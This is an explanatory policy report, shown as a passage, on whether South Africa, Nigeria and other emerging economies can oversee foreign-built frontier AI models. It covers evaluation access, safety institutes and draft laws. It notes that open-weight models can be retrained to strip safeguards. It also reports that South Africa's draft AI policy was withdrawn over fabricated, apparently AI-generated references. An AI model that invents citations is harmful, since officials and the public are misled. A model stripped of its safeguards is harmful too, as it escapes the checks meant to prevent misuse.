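# Can emerging economies oversee frontier AI? South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and India

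## What does it take for a state to oversee an AI model built abroad?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. General-purpose means that one model can do many tasks it wasn't specifically designed for, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug in a program or answering a mother's question about her child's fever. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, but people almost everywhere use them, including in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and India. The governments of these four countries have responded with commissions, national strategies, draft laws and, in India's case, a safety institute. Whether a government can oversee a model built abroad depends on practical matters, such as which company is obliged to answer its questions and whether the government employs anyone who knows how to test the model.

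*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) quotes the British government's definition of frontier AI, under which a model qualifies if it can match or exceed the advanced models of the day. A model that qualified last year can therefore stop qualifying, even if it hasn't changed.

Counts by country are available for "notable" models, a wider group than frontier models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes 59 of the notable models produced in 2025 to institutions in the United States, 35 to institutions in China and 13 to the rest of the world. An earlier count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. Stanford's count uses a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, which includes models for record results,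 historical importance or heavy citation. South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and India do not appear on Stanford's chart for 2025, though the chart covers only selected places. OpenAI alone released 19 of the year's notable models.

### How a foreign model reaches Lagos or Pune

The simplest way for a foreign model to reach users is through its developer's own chat app. When a student in Pune asks ChatGPT a question, a computer controlled by OpenAI generates the answer, and no local company needs to be involved. OpenAI's India head said that India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that the number had doubled since January, but he gave no total (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). In February, OpenAI had put the number above 100 million, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), published by the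 Chinese trade site DoNews. *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026) reports that growth is fastest in Africa and Asia. All of these findings rely on OpenAI's own numbers.

A programming interface, or API, does the same job for software. A developer's program sends text to the model's owner and gets text back. API access was the most common form of release for notable models in 2025, at 45 of 95 by Stanford HAI's count. Cloud companies also resell this access. Customers can call OpenAI's models through Amazon's Bedrock service and have the requests processed inside India, as 杨 noted.

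A local company's AI product is usually built on an API. A bank in Lagos, for example, can put its own name and colours on an assistant that passes every question to a model in another country. The customer may not know this, and quite possibly the regulator doesn't either, since nothing on the screen shows it.

Some developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and test such an open-weight model without asking permission. The United Nations panel says this increases sovereignty, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot withdraw the model later. The panel also says that users can retrain an open-weight model until its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse) weaken or vanish, and that the developer cannot see this happening.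 For a closed model, the panel rates outsiders' control as "none" and the developer's ability to prevent misuse as the greatest of any release type, though still insufficient.

A government that wants a change to a foreign company's chat app has to persuade or compel that company. If the model's weights can be downloaded, there may be nobody to compel except the person running them.

### Four abilities, and a ministry that needs them

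To oversee a model, and not just have a policy on it, a state needs four things. It needs legal authority over the model's providers or users. It needs enough access to query the model and, for some purposes, examine its internal workings. It needs staff or contractors who can design an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do, or of how it behaves when asked to do harm) and interpret the result correctly. And it needs the power to act on what it finds, by forcing a change or taking the product off the market.

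Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer pregnant women's questions by text message, in English and two local languages. A local software firm wins the contract. Its chatbot sends every message through an API to an American company's frontier model, along with the firm's instructions on tone and when to tell a woman to go to a clinic.

The ministry's contract gives it some legal authority over the firm, but it has no contract with the American developer. A statute could give it authority over the developer. Mohanty and Bharadwaj point out that the European Union's AI Office, for example, can exercise legal powers under the EU's AI Act. Without a statute, the ministry has to rely on older laws that may not apply. The medicines regulator may control medical devices, for instance, but never have ruled on whether a chatbot is one. Legal authority may also have little effect in practice.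 The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that reviewed the Kenyan and Zambian AI strategies, doubted that governments could secure compliance with AI rules when they had not managed it for existing data protection laws.

Even with a good contract, the ministry can only talk to the chatbot and can't examine the model behind it. That is probably enough to check its main concern, whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice about bleeding in late pregnancy, because testers can send a thousand messages and have midwives read the replies. It isn't enough to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a poison. The safeguards will make it refuse, and a refusal shows little about what the model could do without them. Testers need a version with the safeguards off and time for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Only the developer of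 a closed model can grant that access or pre-release access, which is permission to test the model before the public can use it. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

A government can store every patient's messages within its borders and still depend on a model it cannot inspect. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) makes this point about public services generally. Processing requests inside the country changes where the computation happens but does not make the weights any more accessible. Access to the current model also may not extend to later versions. If the developer updates the model, a chatbot that midwives checked in March could be giving different answers in June.

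Officials seem most worried about whether they have the skills. In 2026, IDinsight, which evaluates development programmes and has its own AI evaluation guide to promote, ran a roundtable in Geneva with Kenyan diplomats and others. Officials there kept asking what criteria to use for the AI systems they buy, and IDinsight advised them to evaluate the service. One reproductive-health project tracked whether patients took their medication and whether their symptoms cleared up, and paid less attention to benchmark scores. This approach suits a health ministry, which already employs people who know what good antenatal care looks like, but it leaves the foreign model itself unexamined. IDinsight says the worst outcome is an independent evaluator who repeats the seller's performance claims, because officials then trust a figure that nobody checked.

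Checking the model under a chatbot takes much more work than checking the chatbot itself, and the steps and cost involved would stretch rich governments too. The United Nations panel judges that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

Suppose the midwives do find that replies in one of the local languages leave out the advice to go to hospital. The ministry can stop paying. The firm can rewrite its instructions or block the topic, but it cannot retrain a model that it only rents. The developer could retrain it, but the ministry is only a customer of the developer's customer. Withdrawing the chatbot is always possible in principle, but by then the ministry may have closed the telephone line that the chatbot replaced. If the firm had used an open-weight model, the ministry could have kept the version it tested and paid someone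 to improve it in that language, but it would then have had to watch for misuse by itself.

Strength in one of the four abilities doesn't make up for lacking another. A ministry with a strong contract but no testers won't find out what to enforce, and if it has skilled testers but no authority to act on their findings, it can only publish them.

### What an AI safety institute adds

Several governments have tried to gain both skill and access by setting up an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them. Britain launched its institute around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Before then, Mohanty and Bharadwaj write, companies normally briefed officials about the risks of their models. At Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. By June 2024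 the British institute had tested five models. The United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada followed Britain's example, and an international network now links the institutes.

The United States put its AI safety institute inside its standards agency, while Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. Britain's institute has no regulatory powers, so it needs companies to agree to give it access, and other parts of government decide what to do about a bad result. This is the usual arrangement. A country that copies the British model gets, at best, expertise and whatever access it can negotiate. Legal authority and the power to act have to come from elsewhere in the state.

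### Promise and performance

Whether a new institute does even that much depends on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided. Development economists have spent decades studying the gap between announcing a policy and carrying it out. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) called one version of this gap "isomorphic mimicry", a name taken from the sociology of organisations. It means adopting the outward form of a working institution without its function.

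After the violence of the early 2000s in the Solomon Islands, a large international mission set out to restore justice and security. Its showpieces were a modern courthouse and a modern jail, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, and magistrates seldom visited.

Pritchett and colleagues explain how a public body can look capable without being so, even when no one commits fraud. It can earn legitimacy by delivering results or by resembling bodies elsewhere that do. Resemblance is quicker to achieve and easier to show. If donors and international partners reward it, staff have little reason to take risks for the sake of results, and the arrangement can last for decades. Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which outsiders give a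 young organisation tasks far beyond its capacity and the failure discredits it. This could happen to a new institute that must test frontier models in its first year.

The paper's numbers deserve less weight than the mechanism it describes. It estimates how long each country would need to reach Singapore's level of state capability at its average pace since independence. The estimate for Nigeria, 198 years, is the average of results from three indices (82, 111 and 400 years), and the underlying scores are subjective ratings from around 2008. The paper uses India as its example of a country with moderate capability.

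Governments can copy many AI policies and institutions from other countries. Stanford HAI reports that national AI strategies are gaining momentum particularly among lower-income economies, while advanced model development remains concentrated in a few countries. Adopting a strategy doesn't prove that a state is only imitating others. An oversight body that has tested nothing may lack the capacity to do its job, or it may be too new to have started. The difference shows in what the body has done since it was announced.

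Suppose a newspaper prints one of the bad replies and the hypothetical ministry then announces an AI assurance unit. An outsider could use five facts to judge how much has changed.

| Row | What it records | The invented ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Body or duty promised | The institution, or the obligation on companies, that the government announced | An AI assurance unit |
| Legal basis | The law or decision behind it, and the powers that come with it | A ministerial circular, with no power over suppliers |
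| Money | Funds allotted and, where known, spent | No budget line |
| Staff | People in post, especially people who can test a model | Two officials on loan from the IT department |
| Use so far on a frontier model | Tests run, or decisions made because of a test | None |

The same five rows for each of the four countries compare what the government promised with what it has done. The last row matters most. A missing figure in the money or staff row is weaker evidence than a zero, because governments do not always publish budgets or headcounts.

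### Why these four countries

South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and India do not build frontier models, but their governments want to shape how people use them. South Africa started with a commission on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Nigeria and Kenya wrote strategies, and AI bills followed. India set up a safety institute. Comparing four countries with such different resources is a reasonable way to look for signs that one of these instruments gives a state more real oversight than another, though four cases are far too few to prove it.

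The four countries differ widely in population and income. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Nigeria more than 230 million, against roughly 60 million each in South Africa and Kenya. India, Kenya and Nigeria are all lower-middle-income countries in the American College of Gastroenterology's *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), a copy of the Bank's July list. That group runs from $1,176 to $4,635 of national income per head, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification 2026* (2026), and Nigeria is near the bottom of it. The blog post *Nigeria to overtake Algeria as Africa’s third-largest economy in 2026* gives International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures for 2025 of about $285 billion for Nigeria's economy and $426 billion for South Africa's. That is around $1,200 per Nigerian and more than $6,500 per South African, which puts South Africa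 in the upper-middle group, though the comparison is rough because the Bank uses a slightly different measure of income. India's economy is far larger. The IMF expected it to supply 17% of the world's economic growth in 2026, against 1.5% from Nigeria, according to figures in Dubawa's *Breaking down IMF’s ranking of Nigeria as major contributor to world GDP*.

The four countries' AI industries are harder to rank. Kenya is among Africa's top five countries for technology hubs and a leading destination for AI venture capital, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. South Africa, Nigeria and India each have a national on the 40-member United Nations panel, which is some evidence of individual talent but weaker evidence that their ministries could hire such people.

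India has an advantage partly because developers badly want its market. 杨 reported that OpenAI is adding computing capacity there with a data-centre business of the Indian group TCS, starting at 100 megawatts. A company with buildings, contracts and its largest national user base in a country has something to lose if the government objects to a product. If a ministry in Nairobi threatened to block the same product, far less of the developer's business would be at risk.

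## What did South Africa's Fourth Industrial Revolution commission and AI policy produce?

South Africa's government came to AI through the wider idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (4IR), a label for technologies that connect computers to machines and living things, such as AI, robotics, 3D printing, biotechnology and sensor networks. In this numbering, steam drove the first industrial revolution, electricity and the assembly line the second, and computers and the internet the third. Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the phrase in 2015.

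In April 2019 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which he chaired. Its 30 members came from universities, business and civil society. They began work in May 2019 and delivered their report on 6 August 2020, according to The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). The government published the report in the Government Gazette, its official journal, on 23 October 2020.

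The commission's members split into eight workstreams. Seven covered science and technology, infrastructure, skills and the future of work, financing, commercialisation, policy and law, and social and economic impact, and the eighth coordinated the rest. The commission defined 4IR broadly, as an era in which people use connected digital, physical and biological systems to reshape society, the economy and politics. This definition covers frontier AI models as well as the drones that map South African vineyards, which the commissioners discussed.

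### Eight recommendations, five and a half years on

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution compared strategies from Germany, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, Britain and the United Arab Emirates in its *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020). It concluded that a government needs one high-level body to coordinate such a strategy. It also warned that South Africa's public finances were weak, so the state would have to rely on its purchasing power as the country's largest buyer. A health ministry buying a chatbot has that kind of leverage, even if no statute covers the foreign model it runs on.

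The communications department's 2026 draft AI policy best shows what became of the recommendations, because officials had to describe in it what already existed and what was still missing.

| Recommendation in 2020 | Position in the April 2026 draft policy |
|---|---|
| Redesign the skills system, as a priority project for 2020 | A National AI Skills Development Strategy, still to be written |
| Found an AI institute | The institute exists; the department wants its mandate reviewed |
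| Fund state-led research on advanced manufacturing and new materials | General support for industrial plans, nothing specific |
| Secure citizens' data, open up anonymised data, consider a Chief Data Officer | A National Policy on Data and Cloud exists; Chief AI or Digital Officers are a proposal |
| Offer tax breaks and subsidies to new industries | Tax breaks and an AI Innovation Fund, as proposals |
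| Build digital infrastructure, including a government cloud on the national high-performance computing centre | Affordable supercomputing, as a need |
| Update laws and regulation | No dedicated AI legislation |
| Set up a coordination council for the 4IR strategy | No such council among the bodies with a role in AI; a new AI commission is a proposal |

None of the commission's eight recommendations involved testing AI systems. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, hardly any government had thought of testing a language model. The commissioners did write that AI research and implementation skills "must be embedded within the state", and they hoped to achieve this through the institute.

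That institute is the commission's clearest result, but it appears to be in poor condition in 2026. The department called for a review of the institute's mandate and for enough money and staff to let it lead on skills, entrepreneurship and applied research, which suggests that it is underfunded. The department also listed AI hubs at the University of Johannesburg, Tshwane University of Technology and the Central University of Technology, and a military AI hub at Stellenbosch University. Even if well funded, all of these would be places for research and training. An AI safety institute does a different job, and the department proposed one as a separate new body.

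The coordination council is harder to trace. It had a prominent place on the commission's roadmap, alongside detailed plans for data, skills, industry, infrastructure and regulation. In 2026 the department listed seven existing public bodies with a role in AI, including the state research council (CSIR), the Human Rights Commission and the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law. The list left out the coordination council, and the department proposed two new coordinating bodies, an AI commission and a forum of regulators. This suggests that the 2020 council, if it ever met, was not coordinating AI policy by then.

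The least progress was on law reform. The commissioners named five statutes for review, covering space affairs, the space agency, the state broadcasting-signal company Sentech, disaster management and the weather service. These are odd choices for addressing AI risks, and the concern behind them was mainly shared ownership of closed data. The commissioners also wanted legislators trained in the new technologies and foreign platform companies properly regulated and taxed. In the 2026 draft, the department conceded that South Africa still lacked legislation and institutional capacity suited to AI-specific risks such as biased algorithms. Regulators can use older laws such as the Protection of Personal Information Act, which has a section on automated decisions, though these laws may not fully apply to a company in California.

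### From framework to gazette

The AI policy itself began with the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024), which the communications department released for comment that August. The framework is a preliminary step, as its subtitle, "Towards the Development of South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy", indicates. It explains the stages of South African policy-making, gives reasons for having an AI policy and sets out the problem the policy should solve.

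The department received 32 submissions on it. The bibliography of the later draft lists 28 of them, including submissions from banks, insurers, the electricity company Eskom, the City of Cape Town, a child-law centre, Microsoft, Huawei and Kaspersky. It lists none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the department seems not to have heard from most of the companies whose frontier models South Africans use, and it may never have asked them.

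The draft went to Cabinet in February 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expected publication in March and a final policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which runs from April to March. The same month, officials told MPs they envisaged completing the process in 2027/28 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*). Cabinet approved the draft for comment at sittings on 25 March and 1 April, and Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, gazetted it on 10 April. The public had 60 days, until 10 June, to respond.

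The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) was already behind its own schedule when it appeared. It opens with a three-year plan in which Year 1 is 2025/26 and the first task is to finalise the policy. That year ended on 31 March, ten days before the draft was published.

### Seven new bodies

The draft runs to 86 pages and covers schools, satellites, indigenous languages, energy and a good deal else. On the day of publication the news site TechCentral picked out its "bureaucratic ambition" as the most striking thing about it, because the department wanted seven new institutions:

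- a National AI Commission or Office to coordinate policy
- an AI Ethics Board
- an AI Regulatory Authority to monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates
- an ombudsperson's office where people could challenge automated decisions
- an insurance "superfund", modelled on the state fund for road accident victims, for cases where nobody can establish who is liable
- a National AI Safety Institute
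- an "AI-powered" centre to monitor how efficiently services reach people

The department proposed both a regulator and a safety institute. These two bodies matter most to whether South Africa could oversee a frontier model, but the department described them only briefly. The safety institute would work with similar bodies abroad to advance the science of AI safety, and would write and update guidelines. The description doesn't mention testing models, hiring testers or getting access from developers, so the institute could do useful work within its remit without ever running an evaluation.

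The draft was a little firmer about the regulator, which would audit AI systems for fairness and assess their effects on gender equality and human rights. These audits would examine how a bank or a government office uses a system, which is close to what the health ministry in the earlier example could already do by reading a chatbot's replies. The draft also includes one instruction to make foreign providers meet local accountability standards, but no mechanism for doing so. It acknowledges once that highly capable foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) carry "unpredictable risks", which the department said would require further policy development.

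It is also unclear whether there would have been a single AI regulator. Baker McKenzie had understood in February that the government had chosen to work through existing sector regulators. The published draft includes both a new AI Regulatory Authority and a forum in which the communications regulator ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the central bank and others would each keep their own jurisdiction. The first sentence after the draft's list of seven bodies calls the Authority an "AI Regulatory Council". The Ethics Board was to "enforce" ethical governance, though it might take the form of a non-profit company, which would have no enforcement power unless a law gave it some.

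The draft schedules the work of designing the institutions and securing their funding for 2026/27, and gives no amounts. It also leaves some basic choices about regulation for later. It labels a principles-based approach, a "guardrails" approach, a "Just AI" approach and new legislation as options, but also says the policy "advocates" each of the first three.

In a note at the front of the draft, the department explained that it had left the wording open-ended on purpose so that industry and experts could help fill it in, and called the draft a work in progress. That would be reasonable for a first consultation, but the 2024 framework had already served as one. After 32 submissions and another twenty months, readers could fairly expect the department to have ruled out some of the options.

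### Sixty-seven references

On 26 April, sixteen days after publication, Malatsi withdrew the draft. The news site News24 had found that the draft's reference list included works that do not exist. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the minister said the "most plausible" cause was AI-generated citations that nobody had verified. He said the failure was more than technical because it had damaged the policy's credibility, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

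Language models can produce convincing references to works that don't exist, with believable authors, a real journal and a volume number. This is one of their best-known faults, and it is easy to catch because anyone can look up the title.

The reference list has 67 entries, and 28 of them are submissions on the 2024 framework, which the department had in its own files. One careful person could perhaps have looked up the other 39, which are books, articles, reports and web pages, in an afternoon.

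The reference list also has little connection to the policy's text. The draft's 24 footnotes cite about 16 works, nearly all on what AI and machine learning are. The list includes at least seven journal articles about AI law or ethics in South Africa or Africa that no footnote or passage in the policy cites. These articles aren't necessarily false, and the minister's statement didn't name the references that were. But they make the policy look like a work of South African scholarship without being used in it, which is a form of isomorphic mimicry.

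Malatsi gave a fuller account to Parliament's communications committee on 26 May. According to The Star's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026), he said internal checks had not caught the problem before News24 did. He called it a "massive oversight" and admitted that staff had not disclosed their use of AI in compiling the references. He also defended the draft as a starting point for public input and said much of its content had not been seriously challenged. The department had suspended two officials while it investigated. According to MyBroadband, they are accused of using generative AI irresponsibly in drafting the policy.

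The MPs told the department that its presentation was too brief and focused on remedies when they wanted to know what had happened, ITWeb reported the next day. The committee and Malatsi also described the problem differently. Malatsi confined it to the references, but the committee's notice of the meeting referred to allegations that "portions of the document" contained AI-generated content (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). The difference matters because, if AI wrote whole passages, Cabinet unknowingly approved an AI policy that was partly AI's work, rather than officials' own ideas with fake references attached. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the department said it had traced where the fake references may have entered the process, but the investigation was still open on 26 May.

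The gazetted text gives the critics some support, though it can't settle the matter. Besides the expired Year 1 and the regulator with two names, the paragraph on the National AI Commission includes a sentence about the legal status of "the Board" that belongs under the Ethics Board, where it also appears. The only passage on the country's AI institute calls it the "Artificial Institute of South Africa", omitting "Intelligence". People make mistakes like these without AI, but a colleague who read the whole draft would probably have noticed most of them and might also have questioned the references.

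The review process therefore failed. The text passed through the department's quality assurance, the acting director-general (who signed the foreword), the minister, a cluster of other departments and two Cabinet meetings. Each later stage could assume that an earlier one had checked the details, and only quality assurance was ever likely to check the footnotes.

This lapse bears on oversight because an overseer has to check a model's output before relying on it. The output here was a list of titles in English, which is much easier to check than a thousand answers about pregnancy in isiZulu. But the lapse doesn't show that South Africa can't test an AI model, since a government can have a careless policy unit and still hire good engineers. The press also did its job, and the minister acted quickly once he had confirmed the story.

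The withdrawal of South Africa's draft AI policy could be an opportunity, a possibility raised in the subtitle of DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The department would have struggled to fund and staff seven institutions, and a second draft could propose fewer bodies with clearer powers.

### The redraft

Malatsi had told the committee of the withdrawal on 28 April and asked for time to explain it once the internal investigation was complete (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*). Cabinet approved the withdrawal only on 5 June, five days before public comment would have closed. The minister in the Presidency said the reworked policy should set national standards for the ethical use of AI (SAnews, 2026, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*).

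A panel of seven outside experts is now reviewing the document. Its task is to recommend changes or cuts and to replace the bad citations. An official told MPs that the minister would take the panel's advice and that a team in the department that produced the first draft would then redraft the text, ITWeb reported. The department says it is enforcing an internal policy on staff use of AI. The panel will probably catch errors, but its review may not leave the department with staff who can catch them next time.

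In May, the department planned to send a revised policy to Cabinet by November 2026 and open it for comment in January 2027. By late October, the Cabinet deadline had moved to March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. If the department takes until March and again allows 60 days for comment, South Africa will probably not have a final AI policy before the middle of 2027. Any regulator with powers over companies would presumably also need an Act of Parliament.

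In November, officials working on the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs on it. By then MPs were weighing a dedicated AI Act, Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. The officials may have had an innocent reason, since officials often can't discuss a text before their minister or Cabinet has seen it. But the committee had complained in May that the department told it too little. An Act that started in Parliament could also overtake the policy, which was supposed to come first.

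### Computers and people

If the second draft survives and South Africa gets a safety institute, the institute would need computing power and staff. The country has some of both.

South Africa's main public computing facility is the Centre for High-Performance Computing, which the 2020 commissioners wanted to turn into the base of a government cloud. Six years later, the department still described affordable supercomputing as something the country needed to establish. Its draft contains two conflicting approaches and does not choose between them. One passage recommends partnerships with international cloud companies and computing capacity abroad, partly to reduce demand on the strained electricity supply. The next bullet point presents "A contrary view" that foreign infrastructure puts sensitive South African data at risk, and calls for plans to reduce the country's reliance on American and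 Chinese hardware.

In late October 2026, TechCentral reported that LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, could help to close South Africa's AI computing gap. Researchers with time on such a machine could run a large open-weight model, test it at length and retrain it on South African languages. It would help little with closed models, because testers would still need the developer's permission. The supercomputer's owner would also set the terms of use, which may suit a research project but be awkward for a regulator bringing a case.

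The shortage of skilled people is the harder problem. The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution reported that only about 12% of South Africans had a qualification beyond school. It called human capital the country's biggest constraint on competitiveness, even though South Africa ranked 46th of 141 countries for its capacity to innovate. This combination is common in middle-income countries with a few strong universities, where employers at home and abroad compete for a small group of capable researchers.

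The department knew this and proposed fellowships, exchange programmes, a scheme to draw on South Africans living overseas and a more focused effort to retain skilled people. An editorial in the *South African Journal of Bioethics and Law*, *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National …* (2026), noted the draft's strong support for research at public universities and research councils. The priorities it listed include local languages, health data and climate applications, which are all sensible for South Africa, but not safety testing of advanced models. If the institute and its hubs become well funded, they will train people who could learn to test frontier models, but the draft gave them no reason to do so.

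The five rows from the invented ministry's table look like this for South Africa in early December 2026.

| Row | South Africa |
|---|---|
| Body or duty promised | Seven bodies in a draft that Cabinet has withdrawn, including an AI regulator and a safety institute; a separate AI institute for research and training exists |
| Legal basis | None for the seven bodies; existing regulators keep their general powers, for example over personal data |
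| Money | No amounts in the draft, which left funding to 2026/27; the department wanted the AI institute "sufficiently" funded |
| Staff | Nobody in the seven bodies; seven outside experts advising on the redraft; no published count of people who can test a frontier model |
| Use so far on a frontier model | None on public record |

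## What did Nigeria's AI strategy and bill produce?

Nigeria, unlike South Africa, has a finished AI strategy. A bill that would let a government agency audit AI systems and suspend dangerous ones has also been before its parliament, the National Assembly, since July 2024. AI policy is handled by the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (FMCIDE) and an agency beneath it, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which both regulates and promotes IT.

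### A strategy with several launch dates

In April 2024 the ministry gathered about 120 Nigerian experts, some living abroad, for a four-day workshop that produced a first version. A fuller draft, FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), followed in August. The minister, Bosun Tijani, launched the strategy in Lagos in April 2025 (Ozibo, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*, 2025). The final text, covering 2025 to 2029, came out on 19 September 2025. In March 2026 the strategy was ready for rollout but awaiting approval from the National Assembly, according to Tech Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026), although a government doesn't normally need a vote to carry out its own strategy. A month later the government published a report on the strategy's first two years, counting from the workshop, although the final text was only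 seven months old.

The ministry consulted widely. The final version of NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) credits about 150 contributors, including employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The strategy's goals are economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. The ministry divided the work into five pillars: infrastructure, an "ecosystem" of companies and researchers, adoption of AI in sectors such as farming and health, ethics, and governance. It also set targets for at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35 to gain AI skills and for unemployment to fall by five percentage points. Meeting the skills target would mean tens of millions of people gaining AI skills. By April 2026, the government had counted 700,000 people reached by AI training, 350,000 of them through one Microsoft programme.

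On ethics and governance, the ministry promised a group of expert advisers, a standard ethics assessment for AI projects before deployment, an independent regulator and a national framework for managing AI risk. The regulator would enforce a set of national principles, settle disputes and review how organisations use AI. The draft's risk chapter takes its main categories from the consulting firm PwC. The risks include job losses, bias, misleading models and attacks on AI systems. As with South Africa's proposed audits, a regulator could investigate most of these risks by looking at how organisations use a system. None of the draft's ethics and governance initiatives would have officials measure what a model can do.

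Nigeria has promised more than this abroad. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined 27 other jurisdictions in committing to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026). These thresholds are useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed them.

Few of the strategy's commitments seem to have a budget or a deadline of their own. In the 2024 draft, the page titled "Implementation Plan" has headings for coordination, milestones, monitoring and funding, but no text under them. The final version has 34 implementation strategies. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the ministry as responsible for the strategy and NITDA as a main implementer. The government reported there that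 it has a way to monitor progress and that nobody has evaluated the strategy yet. Folake Balogun, covering a review of African AI policies for the newspaper BusinessDay, wrote that Nigeria's implementation was impressive but its committed financing fell short.

Nigeria has money for building AI and training people, but NCAIR's two-year report, *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), lists none for a national regulator or for testing frontier models. It lists ₦12 billion (about $9 million) of government money for six digital research clusters and more than ₦30 billion of public investment in innovation centres at universities. Foreign donors and companies paid for much of the rest. Most of the headline figure of $1.85 billion in AI investment is for private data centres. The achievements listed include a feature film about AI, and Tijani warned readers not to credit the strategy with every activity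 in the report.

### The centre NITDA already had

Nigeria set up the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) inside NITDA in November 2020. Its official role covers AI research, training and governance, but most of its visible work is on research and training. For instance, it ran a contest for AI tools for livestock farmers that drew 497 applications. Its best-known product is N-ATLAS, a publicly downloadable model for Nigerian languages that the government launched with the local company Awarri.

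Publishing a model takes some of the same skills as testing one, such as running it on suitable hardware and scoring its answers. NCAIR is therefore probably the best place in the Nigerian government to look for future testers, and a natural place to check how foreign models handle Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. But some of these skills may be at Awarri instead, and NCAIR has not published how many technical staff it has. Olubunmi Ajala, its director when the final strategy came out, has also advised the minister, coordinated the research for the two-year report and taken part in the expert process behind the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ajala is well qualified to run a testing team, but the team would need other people with similar experience.

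In February 2025, the government added a National AI Trust of ten AI experts and some ministers to guide investment and responsible use. The ethics expert group was still a plan in August 2026.

### A bill about paperwork, with powers over AI

The ministry drafted the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill in 2024, mainly to give electronic records, contracts and signatures the same legal force as paper ones. FMCIDE's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2024* (2024) also has sections on cutting paper documents and publishing in an electronic Gazette. The bill's AI provisions would give NITDA more power over AI than any South African body has. According to Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, NITDA would become the central AI regulator for the public and private sectors. Companies that develop or deploy AI would have to keep their systems fair,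 secure and under human oversight, and take more precautions where a system could do more harm. This approach resembles the European Union's AI Act.

The bill leaves NITDA to write the risk classes, Adaramola explains. NITDA would have to consider a system's purpose, how widely people use it, how likely, serious and reversible its harm would be, and how much it does without human control. But Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's ICT and cybersecurity committee, told a Lagos conference in July 2026 that the bill sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories, each with its own requirements, according to ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). The Senate committee amended the bill in 2025 and 2026, so he and Adaramola may have been describing different versions.

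High-stakes systems in finance, public administration and surveillance would need an annual impact assessment, according to WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026). An impact assessment is a written account of what a system does, whom it could harm and what its operator has done about that. The health ministry's chatbot in the earlier example would probably need one, but the local firm that built it could describe only the chatbot, not the underlying model.

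NITDA could also audit companies, accredit private AI auditors, order corrections and suspend a system that posed an imminent risk. Fines would reach ₦10 million, about $7,300, or 2% of a company's gross revenue in Nigeria the year before. A foreign developer earning $20 million a year from Nigerians would be fined at most $400,000, so suspension is the more serious threat. The bill also covers service providers established outside Nigeria, which would settle, at least on paper, whether NITDA has authority over a company in California. Nigerian regulators have already penalised Meta without such a law.

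Another provision would create a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new AI products under NITDA's supervision. Officials could learn a good deal about local products this way, but a frontier developer seems unlikely to bring an unreleased model to it.

### "This week"

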